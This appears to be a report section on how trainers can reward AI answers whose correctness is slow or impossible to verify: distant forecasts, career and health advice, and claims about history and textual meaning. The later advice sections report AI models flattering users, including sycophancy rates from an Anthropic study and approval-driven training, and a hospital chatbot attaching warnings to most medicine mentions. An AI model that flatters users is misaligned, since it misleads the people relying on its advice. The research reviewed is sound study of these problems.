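Trainers can check distant forecasts for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If a model gives a 60% chance that a country will adopt the euro by 2040 and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since 60% and 40% would be consistent but could both be badly mistaken. After forecasting training, Chandak and colleagues' model was more consistent on most such tests, but less consistent on this one, which compares an event with its negation.

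A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose the question is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, the forecast never gets a score, and a prediction market has to refund everyone's money (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI systems will still answer such questions, and trainers can score the answers whose conditions come true. But those scores may be a poor guide to the other answers, because the conditions that occur tend to be the more ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition caused the result.

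Scores also don't measure the reasons behind a forecast. Suppose two economists each give an 80% chance of a recession next year, one because of tariffs and the other because of weak banks. If the recession comes, they get the same score, even if only one understood why. Further questions, such as whether imports or bank lending will fall first, can sometimes distinguish them. But when two explanations lead to the same probability for every question that anyone can resolve, forecasting scores can't show which one is true.

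## Advice whose results come late and have many causes

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system whether to leave a hospital job for one at a small software company, and the system recommends the move. To reward that answer by its results, a trainer would have to wait to see how the new career went, separate the effect of the advice from luck, and work out how the nurse would have done by staying. A forecast can usually be checked just by waiting, as with a forecast of the gasoline price in April. But even if the nurse spent a happy decade in software, the trainer wouldn't know whether the move was right, because staying might have turned out even better.

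Delay, noise and confounding are each a problem on their own, and they need different remedies. Confounding means that a third factor, such as ambition, affects both whether people follow the advice and how they fare afterwards.

### One round of feedback per decade

If testing a program takes ten seconds, one computer can score about 3 million attempts a year, and a thousand computers can score 3 billion. If a trainer judges career advice by how satisfied people are ten years later, the trainer gets no scores until then.

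The delay in getting results is a bigger problem than their number, because a company with enough users could collect a million ten-year results at once. Reinforcement learning works in rounds, and each round needs new grades, so 1,000 rounds with a ten-year check would take 10,000 years. The trainer could make many updates from one batch of results, but the model would then be learning from answers that a very different model gave. Results arriving now would be for advice given in 2016, four years before GPT-3.

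The world also changes. Advice in 2016 to become a translator may have been sound given what anyone could have known then, but its results may be a poor guide to what a model should recommend today.

Keeping track of people over such periods is also hard. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. It also warns that nobody may still be reliably measuring the relevant quantity when a forecast falls due. "You'll be happier there" is also too imprecise to judge, and nobody may be reliably measuring the person's happiness when the time comes to check it.

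Can anyone see that far ahead in the first place? The best evidence comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last deadline had passed in 2022. These are average Brier scores over all three periods, where lower is better:

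| Topic | Specialists | Others | Growth in error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Forecasts on both topics became less accurate the further they reached into the future, and accuracy fell two and a half times as fast for borders, where specialists had no advantage. Still, the specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons and both groups' forecasts about borders beat a formula that used the actual frequency of such changes, which no real forecaster could have known in advance.

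That is somewhat encouraging, but the study had only 15 specialists on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance, and a person's working life changes far more often than Europe's borders do.

Trainers can avoid the wait by using old records, much as they train forecasting models on last year's events. Millions of people changed jobs in 2016, and some have answered surveys ever since. But these people chose whether to change jobs, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself caused.

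### Separating good advice from luck

Even a trainer who could see ten years ahead would learn very little about whether the advice was good from what happened to one nurse, because companies fail, managers leave and people fall ill whatever anyone advised.

To find out whether advice helps on average, a researcher can compare a group that received it with a group that didn't. If each group has n people and individual results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To detect a real difference δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

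n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

For a yes-or-no result with a 50% success rate, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The number of people needed then depends on how much the advice raises that rate:

| Improvement in success rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 |

Two points would be a respectable effect for a single conversation, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

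A trainer doesn't have to settle whether each piece of advice was good, because training pools the results of many questions. The trainer can treat the ten-year result as a very poor verifier. If good advice leads to a satisfied person 52% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time, Youden's index, J, is 0.02, so training pushes in the right direction, but on average only a fiftieth as strongly as it would with a perfect verifier. Enough reports can therefore make up for the noise, at least for a company with many millions of users who are willing to report back.

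### When followers would have done better anyway

Confounding is worse than noise because it can make the push point the wrong way. Statisticians describe it in terms of potential outcomes, the results that a person would have under each option. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Yₜ(u) for the result that person u would have with a treatment t, and Y꜀(u) for the result the same person would have with the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference:

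effect on u = Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Nobody can observe both outcomes, since the nurse either moves or stays. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Sometimes a reasonable assumption can replace the missing observation, as when someone flicks a light switch and assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That won't work for careers. A researcher can still estimate the average effect across many people, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), by observing some of them with the treatment and others without it, but can't learn what would have happened to any one of them otherwise.

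The estimate is only as good as the match between the two groups. Suppose a model advises 200 people to change jobs. Half of them have savings and good contacts, and half have neither. The move makes everybody's prospects worse by ten percentage points, but the well-placed half are much more likely to risk it:

| | Number who move | Number who stay | Satisfied later if they move | Satisfied later if they stay |
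|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 well-placed people | 80 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| 100 other people | 20 | 80 | 30% | 40% |
| What a survey would show | 100 | 100 | 62% | 48% |

Of the 100 people who moved, 56 well-placed people and 6 others are satisfied, or 62%. Of the 100 who stayed, 16 well-placed people and 32 others are satisfied, or 48%. Had the movers stayed, 72% of them would have been satisfied, so moving lowered their satisfaction rate by 10 points. The advice appears to have raised it by 14 points because the movers started with a 24-point advantage over those who stayed.

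Surveying a million people would give the same 14 points with a smaller margin of error. A model rewarded on these results would learn to recommend the move, and more data would make it more confident. Comparing people within each row gives the right answer, −10, but only if somebody recorded who had savings and contacts. Nobody records everything that matters, and some factors, such as ambition, are hard to record at all.

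Researchers have measured how large such errors get by estimating the same effect twice, once from a randomised experiment and once from people who chose for themselves. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde did this for an American job programme. In the experiment, the programme raised men's earnings by about $900 a year. A simple comparison with men in a national survey, most of whom had never been as badly off as the participants, implied a loss of over $15,000. Adjusting for age, schooling and race still left a loss of about $8,000.

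Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba showed in 1999 that matching participants with people who were similar, including in their earlier earnings, gave an estimate close to the experimental result. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended heavily on which participants the analysis included. There is often an adjustment that works, but it is hard to tell which one without the experiment.

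The problem persists even with far more data. Brett Gordon and colleagues (2019) examined 15 advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 500 million observations and detailed information on the users. In half of the experiments, estimates that ignored the random assignment were wrong by a factor of about three, whichever method the researchers tried. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of this kind sometimes even got the direction of the effect wrong in a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play.

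The best-known medical case is hormone therapy after menopause. In a long-running study of American nurses, women who took hormones had roughly 40% less heart disease than women who didn't. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a common hormone combination or a placebo, and in its first results, in 2002, the hormone group had 29% more heart disease. Miguel Hernán and colleagues (2008) got much closer to the trial's result by reanalysing the nurses' data as if it came from a trial, counting from the time each woman started taking hormones. So part of the gap came from comparing established users with non-users, and part from the women's ages, though people often blame all of it on hormone users being healthier and richer to begin with. The reanalysis is somewhat reassuring about careful work with old records, but it came six years after the trial had shown what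 to look for.

### Assigning advice at random

Random assignment removes confounding because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's savings or ambition. The economist Steven Levitt applied this to decisions such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. According to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*, 22,500 people who couldn't decide let him toss a virtual coin for them.

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) found that people who made a big change were much happier six months later, however their coin had landed. That comparison has the same flaw as the survey of job-changers, so the paper also compared people by how the coin landed. Those whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and they were also happier six months later. This is much better evidence that change helps, at least for people undecided enough to consult a coin. It is not evidence about people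 with a clear preference, or about how anyone feels ten years later.

An AI company could run this kind of experiment fairly easily, since language models already vary their answers at random. When moving and staying were both defensible, the model could recommend one of them at random, and the company could then compare the outcomes of the two groups. Each group would have to include the people who ignored the advice, because leaving them out would bring back the confounding.

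Counting people who were offered advice but didn't use it dilutes the measured effect. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a random half of certain doctors' patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointment. Only 17% used it. The offer lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, which implies a drop of about 27 points among those who used the chatbot. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting the smaller effect takes about 35 times as many people.

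Dropout can also bias the results, even when the advice was assigned at random. If people whose new job went badly are less likely to answer a survey ten years later, the advice will look better than it was. And a company can randomise only between answers it would be willing to defend, so nobody will ever run an experiment that tells some people to ignore chest pain.

### Early results in place of late ones

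When outcomes are slow, doctors often use a surrogate, an early result that stands in for the one that matters. In trials of AIDS drugs, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, long before they could compare death rates. For the nurse, a surrogate might be salary or satisfaction after one year.

A surrogate can predict the final result very well and still be useless for judging a treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what else it needs. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final result, then:

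P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

This condition means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the person had doesn't help us predict the final result. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. First-year salary fails this condition if the software job pays more but wears people out, because two people with the same salary would then have different prospects depending on which job they took.

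The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when the condition fails. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so many doctors reasonably prescribed them. The trial first confirmed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats of about 1,500 patients, then randomly assigned those patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate in nearly everyone but were causing deaths in some other way.

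One way to lower this risk is to combine several early results. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index in 2019, which works in three steps:

1. In older data that include both early and late results, fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones.
2. Apply the formula to each person in a new experiment, as soon as the early results are in.
3. Compare the average prediction for the people who got the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

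This requires Prentice's condition to hold for the early results taken together. The formula that fits the old data must also hold in the new experiment, and no hidden factor can affect both the early and the late results in the old data.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, using nine years of results from a randomised experiment. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's average effect on employment over the nine years. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) applied a different version of the method to the same programme. Its estimates got closer to the true long-term effect as it used more measures, such as earnings and welfare payments, and more quarters, from 16 up to 32, which is only a year short of the full nine.

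Companies that run websites have the most experience with surrogates. Sigerson and colleagues summarised the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. These conditions are easy for a surrogate because two months is not long and the early measure is usually the same metric as the late one.

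The exceptions are closer to the case of advice. Facebook weakened its clickbait filters for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were most likely when a change affected the quality of content, which matters a great deal in a chatbot's advice. They also preferred to learn surrogates from a large collection of past long-run experiments, but few platforms have one, and none can exist yet for the ten-year results of AI advice.

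Simulation is another way to avoid waiting for results. According to MIT Sloan, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests to recent models for financial advice, then simulated people following that advice from age 22 to 89. Stanford GSB reports that the advice was generally good for the long term, but its quality varied considerably with how people wrote their requests. The method suits saving and investing because economists know roughly how incomes, taxes and returns behave, though the results can be no better than the assumptions about them. Nobody has a comparable model for predicting how a nurse will get on with new colleagues.

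### Trials of people who asked an AI system

Researchers have begun to test AI advice directly, and the trial closest to the nurse's question is from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

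Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, and right after the conversation it had been slightly worse. The estimated difference at follow-up was close enough to zero to rule out a large average benefit. Some people could still have received good advice and others bad advice, and three weeks is too short to tell whether a career move was worthwhile.

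The same trial contains a case of confounding. Well-being rose more among people who followed the model's advice about their problem than among people who ignored it. But it rose at least as much among people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, or that the same people tend to report both following advice and feeling better.

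A system built to support well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of one such app, Flourish, at several universities. The app helped protect its users against declines in mindfulness and flourishing over a semester. The two results don't really conflict, because using an app for months differs in many ways from having one conversation with GPT-4o.

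Medical trials have clearer outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly gave some clinicians an AI assistant that reviewed their notes, at a cost of about four cents per patient. Experts who read a sample of the records judged the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, but chance could easily explain that difference.

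The trial was too small to show whether the better treatment plans made a difference. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients in each group, according to the formula for n. It would take more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial had about 4,700, which is large by most standards, and its outcome took only two weeks.

Better answers may also fail to help the people who need them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios with known answers. Working alone, the AI models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people using those models did so in only about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44%, no better than people using a search engine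 or any other source they liked. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may well be better at getting missing details from users. Still, the accuracy of a model's answers was a poor surrogate in this study for what happens to the people who read them.

Other results are hard to interpret even when the experiment is large and sound. At the Chinese hospital, patients who were offered the chatbot got fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests, and were less satisfied with their visit. The chatbot had attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests with almost no caveats. Chen and colleagues don't say whether patients were better off, since some of the avoided drugs may have been needed and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary. A trainer would have to decide what counts as a good outcome before rewarding the chatbot.

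### Why approval fills the gap

It is much easier to find out whether the user liked the answer. Unlike real results, thumbs-up clicks arrive within seconds and in enormous numbers, and they are free to collect. They are also somewhat informative, because the nurse knows things about her own life that the model doesn't and can tell at once if the advice ignores her mortgage. But she clicks before she has resigned, so her approval can't depend on how the move turns out.

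People often ask for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of a million conversations from March and April and found that about 6% asked what the user should do in their personal life. Just over half of these were about health or careers, followed by relationships and money.

An automatic grader then looked for sycophancy, meaning praise or agreement that the user wants to hear but the facts don't support. A typical example is telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. The rates differed a lot by subject:

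| Subject of the conversation | Share with sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against an answer, and they pushed back most often about relationships. The rates were highest on topics where there is the least to check an answer against, though the study can't show that training on approval was the cause. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral after hearing one side of a story.

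Experiments give a more direct reason to distrust approval as a sign that advice helped. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. When participants discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic model, they became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly.

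How much people like advice can also be unrelated to its effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people with a chance of winning £97 decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI system's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they gave.

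In Prentice's terms, approval is a surrogate for the result. Good advice raises approval, but so does flattery, which doesn't improve the result. A model trained hard on approval will give whichever is easier, so approval can rise without better results, much as the heart drugs removed the extra beats without protecting the patients.

Anthropic reduced sycophancy in relationship advice by training Claude on invented conversations, with another copy of Claude grading its answers against a written description of how Claude should behave. On a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, although other changes between the models may have contributed. The grader could recognise flattery, but it had no more information than the user about whether a couple should stay together.

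The company acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. It proposes interviewing people some time after they receive guidance, which would at least let them judge the advice after trying it. But when Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, advice about personal problems scored no higher than suggestions about hobbies.

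## Claims about the past and about what texts mean

A trainer can learn how a career move turns out by waiting, but waiting rarely helps with a claim about the past, because evidence of past events tends to decay.

Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914, and anyone can look up the date. The reason is much harder to establish. On 3 August, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued in Parliament that Britain could not stand by while Germany violated Belgium's neutrality. Some historians think Belgium was the main reason. Others think Grey and his allies would have fought anyway to save France, and that Belgium mostly helped them win over the rest of the cabinet and the public.

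Claims about causes, motives, authorship and significance go beyond what a dated record shows. A claim about a cause implies something about what would have happened without it. A claim about a motive is about what someone was thinking, and whether a war ended an era depends partly on what counts as an era. Historians settle some of these claims, but they have to weigh evidence, which is sometimes evenly balanced.

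### Evidence that fits both accounts

Underdetermination is the state in which the available evidence fits two or more incompatible claims about equally well. Probability theory gives it an exact form:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | account A) / P(evidence | account B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a historian starts with even odds between A, that Britain fought for Belgium, and B, that it would have fought for France anyway. Grey was very likely to stress Belgium in either case, because it was his most persuasive argument. If the chance of such a speech is 90% under both accounts, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay even, and twenty more speeches like it wouldn't change them.

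Other evidence is more useful. On 2 August, hours before Germany gave Belgium its ultimatum, the cabinet promised to defend the French coast against the German fleet. A historian who thinks this promise twice as likely under B as under A should move to 2 to 1 in favour of B. Another may think it almost as likely under A as under B, because Britain and France had already divided their naval duties. No experiment can show which historian has the right ratio.

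The ratio is easier to find when someone knows how the past produced the present. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, describe a system with two states, 0 and 1. If it started in 0, it has a 96% chance of being in 0 now, and if it started in 1, that chance is 2%. Finding it in 0 therefore favours a start in 0 by 0.96/0.02, or 48 to 1, well above the threshold of 8 that the statistician Richard Royall suggested for strong evidence. A start in 0 may still be unlikely. If only one such system in a hundred starts there, odds of 1 to 99 become 48 to 99, about a one-in-three chance.

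The same arithmetic can sometimes identify an author, because writers leave samples of their habits. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve of the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, which had appeared under a shared pen name. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words. Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about 0.2 times. If uses fell at random, the chance of a 2,000-word essay containing no "upon" would be 0.25% if Hamilton wrote it and 67% if Madison did, a ratio of about 270. Writers tend to repeat words they have already used, so Mosteller and Wallace used a more cautious model and combined many words. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve essays. Nobody can do this for the *Iliad*, because the only other long poem that might be by the same poet is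 the *Odyssey*, and its authorship is just as uncertain.

### How evidence fades

Suppose a manuscript says that an army marched north, and each time a scribe copies it there is a 1% chance that "north" becomes "south" or the reverse. One copy is excellent evidence of what the original said. Each further copy multiplies the gap between the chance of a match and the chance of a mismatch by 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, so after n copies:

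likelihood ratio = (1 + 0.98ⁿ) / (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| Number of copies in the chain | Chance that the last one matches the original | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.9 |
| 50 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.0001 |

After 100 copies, a manuscript that reads "north" is barely evidence that the original did, and after 500, relying on it is practically no better than guessing.

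The example is a simple case of a theorem that Sober and Steel apply to evolution. The theorem covers any system that can get from each state to every other, can also stay where it is, and has constant chances of changing that depend only on its present state. In such a system, information about the past shrinks exponentially towards zero. The theorem is pure mathematics, but whether a real process meets its conditions is an empirical question, and some don't. Without mutation, a population in which one trait has replaced another stays that way permanently. If the trait spread by chance alone, the fact that everyone now has it favours, by 20 to 1, the hypothesis that everyone had it at some past time over the hypothesis that 5% did, however long ago that time was.

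Many descendants can also make up for the loss. If a hundred manuscripts come from the original by separate chains of a hundred copies each, about 57 of them will typically keep the original word. A single manuscript favours its version by only 1.3 to 1, but a majority of 57 to 43 favours its version by about 42 to 1. This works only if the chains are separate. A hundred manuscripts made from one late copy are good evidence of what that copy said but almost no evidence of what the original said. The same is true of a hundred web pages that repeat one news report.

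It is less obvious which similarities matter most. Whales and fish both have fins, but Darwin saw that this is poor evidence of a close relationship, because fins are useful to any animal that swims. Shared features that are useless or harmful are much better evidence. Textual scholars reason the same way about manuscripts. Two copies may share a correct spelling for many reasons, but if they share an odd mistake, one scribe probably copied it from the other or both took it from the same source.

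### Whether enough traces survive

Philosophers of science disagree about how much of the past we can expect to recover. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, gives the best-known argument for confidence, which is that events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, it scatters dozens of pieces of glass, and a few of them are enough to show what happened. Someone could have prevented the accident by catching the ball, but to hide it afterward they would have to remove nearly all the pieces.

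Cleland compares scientists who study the distant past to detectives. The scientists propose rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others. For example, the rock layer from the end of the dinosaurs' age contains iridium, quartz deformed by shock, tiny glass droplets, and soot at tens of thousands of times its normal level. Only the impact of a large object from space is known to produce all of these. The iridium first suggested an impact, but the other traces would be strong evidence for one even without it.

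In 2005 the philosopher Derek Turner argued that natural processes destroy many traces of the past, and that what scientists know about those processes can give them reason to expect that they will never find evidence favouring one of two rival hypotheses over the other. For example, a ball dropped from anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. Turner's main example was the colour of dinosaurs. Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs* confirms that scientists had assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation.

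The example was unlucky, because at about that time Jakob Vinther, a graduate student working on squid ink, thought of looking in fossil feathers for melanosomes, microscopic structures that hold pigment. According to The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, even his supervisor was doubtful. But the fossils did contain melanosomes, and their shapes differ with the pigment they hold. By 2010 researchers had reported that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

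Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, admits that he lost the bet but denies that this proves the optimists right. One success is little evidence about other questions, and it tends to raise finer ones, such as what colour the hatchlings were. Dinosaurs could probably also see ultraviolet light, so we still know little about how they looked to one another. Some questions do seem hopeless. So few animals become fossils that we can't learn from the rocks exactly how many *Tyrannosaurus rex* were alive when the asteroid struck. Turner distinguishes a bet that present methods will fail, which would have been right about dinosaur colours, from a bet that all future methods will fail. The second bet is riskier, but he thinks it perfectly safe for questions such as whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago.

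In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland answers Turner's earlier work by arguing that the asymmetry rests on well-confirmed physics. Explosions and collisions don't reverse themselves, and waves spread outwards from their source. That is good evidence that traces exist somewhere, but Cleland had already conceded that they may be too small or scattered for any human to decode. Any light that escaped into space from Julius Caesar's tenth birthday is now about 2,100 light-years away, and nobody can catch up with it. Turner is right that we have to investigate case by case how much readable evidence survives.

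Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, challenges a different assumption, that traces are the only evidence about the past. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about the twelfth century, and within a few centuries the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out. Bones are traces of the moa, and baskets and rat remains are traces of the settlers. To link the settlers to the extinction, researchers must also infer a connection between the two past events. Analogies with other extinctions can support that inference, and so can computer simulations, which researchers can run whenever they like. Currie also thinks that pessimists underestimate how often scientists invent or borrow new techniques, as Vinther did.

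Currie's optimism is easy to overstate. He suspects that the general claim that humans killed off the world's large animals is false, but he is optimistic about it because testing it will teach scientists a lot. Miyake, in *Adrian Currie, Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, says Currie's model partly reconciles the other two positions by treating traces as ripples, which spread out but also fade. Currie gives a good reason to fund research on hard questions about the past, but it is little help to a trainer who needs a verdict this week.

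### Two burned texts

As with the dinosaur feathers, new methods can recover ancient texts that seemed lost. In AD 79, Vesuvius buried a library at Herculaneum and turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal. After diggers found them in the 1750s, attempts to unroll them destroyed many, and those still closed seemed unreadable. Entrants in a recent public competition used X-ray scans to separate the layers of one closed scroll on a computer, and trained models to recognise the faint texture of the ink. By early 2024 they had read more than 2,000 characters of a Greek philosophical work on pleasure.

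In May 1824, a month after Lord Byron died, a group including his friends and his publisher burned his memoirs in a London fireplace. Several people had read them and left remarks about them, but unless an unknown copy exists, the text is gone. The scrolls became readable because the charcoal still held the ink, but more computing power can't recover text from ash. An AI system could write a convincing imitation of the memoirs, and nobody could tell how much of it was right.

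### Author, reader and translator

Readers can have a complete text and still disagree about what it means. The last lines of Wordsworth's poem "A slumber did my spirit seal", which describe a dead woman "rolled round in earth's diurnal course, with rocks, and stones, and trees", fit at least two readings. The critic Cleanth Brooks found horror in them because she is now as lifeless as a stone, while F. W. Bateson found comfort in them because she has become part of nature.

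E. D. Hirsch discussed this disagreement in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that a text means what its author meant by it, which makes evidence from outside the poem relevant. Wordsworth tended at the time to think of rocks and trees as alive, so Hirsch considered Bateson's reading more probable. Hirsch distinguished this fixed meaning from a text's significance, which changes with the reader. Someone who has just lost a daughter may find the poem unbearable, but on Hirsch's view its meaning is the same.

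Hans-Georg Gadamer had rejected this picture in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argued that readers can't step out of their own time. They come to a text with expectations, revise them when they don't fit, and reach an understanding that combines the text's outlook with their own. He concluded that a text's meaning always goes beyond what its author had in mind. Hirsch objected that if meaning changes with each generation, no reading can be wrong, because there is nothing stable to be wrong about. A follower of Gadamer can answer that the wording still limits how the poem can be read. Anyone who finds it comforting has to account for the line "No motion has she now, no force". That answer rules out careless readings, but it can leave several careful ones possible. Hirsch's view has a gap as well, since Wordsworth may never have decided between horror and comfort.

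Hirsch's and Gadamer's theories imply different obstacles to checking an interpretation. Hirsch treats an interpretation as a claim about what was in somebody's mind, so it has a right answer even if the evidence is gone, as with Caesar's sneeze. On Gadamer's theory, there may be no single right answer.

W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but "attached part of a rabbit" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But asking this requires a translation of "same", and if the word the linguist chooses means "belonging to the same animal", the odd translation still fits. Quine concluded that two conflicting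 translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers would ever say, and that nothing would make one correct rather than the other.

Noam Chomsky replied that Quine's argument shows only ordinary underdetermination. Physicists can also fit their data with rival theories, and they don't conclude that there is no fact about which is true. Quine answered that even all the facts of physics together would leave the choice of translation open. Gareth Evans looked for evidence that Quine had missed. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, people should say "white gavagai" when they see the white foot of a brown rabbit. If they refuse, "rabbit" is the better translation. A defender of Quine can reinterpret "white" too, though each reinterpretation makes the translation more contrived. In practice, translators assume that other people talk about whole animals, and they have far more trouble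 with ordinary ambiguity than with Quine's problem.

Despite these doubts, textual evidence can still rule out some claims. Medieval popes supported their claims to power with a document in which the fourth-century emperor Constantine gives the pope authority over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery, partly by pointing out words that no Roman of Constantine's time would have used, such as "satraps" for Roman officials. Latin free of such errors would not have proved the document genuine, because a better forger could have avoided them.

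Interpretations of a text can fail in the same way. When Hamlet threatens to "make a ghost of him that lets me", he means anyone who tries to stop him, because "let" could then mean "hinder". A reader who takes "let" in its modern sense is mistaken on almost any theory of interpretation, and a good dictionary is enough to show it. A trainer could therefore mark some interpretations wrong with little effort, but would rarely have grounds to mark one as right.

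### History tests for AI systems

Tests of historical knowledge mostly avoid these problems by taking experts' answers as correct. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes HiST-LLM, a 2024 test drawn from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record the features of past societies. The test has 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models scored between 33.6% and 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The options separate directly attested features from those experts have inferred, so a model can be right about a society and still be marked wrong. These scores are useful only as a baseline, because the models are now very old.

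Newer evidence is patchy. As of June 2026, *Reasoning4Sciences* had found no systematic history test of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) used material based on China's imperial examinations to compare leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The models were competitive at historical reasoning and writing policy essays. They did far worse at explaining terms and answering factual questions than historians who had reference books.

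The models did worst where answers are easiest to check, perhaps because reference books help most with those questions and because it is harder to tell a sound essay from one that merely seems learned. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) gives models the open-ended questions from Poland's school-leaving history exam and compares their marks with the spread of human marks. It notes that an earlier Polish test used only multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to mark automatically, and that models have done worse on history from outside the English-speaking world.

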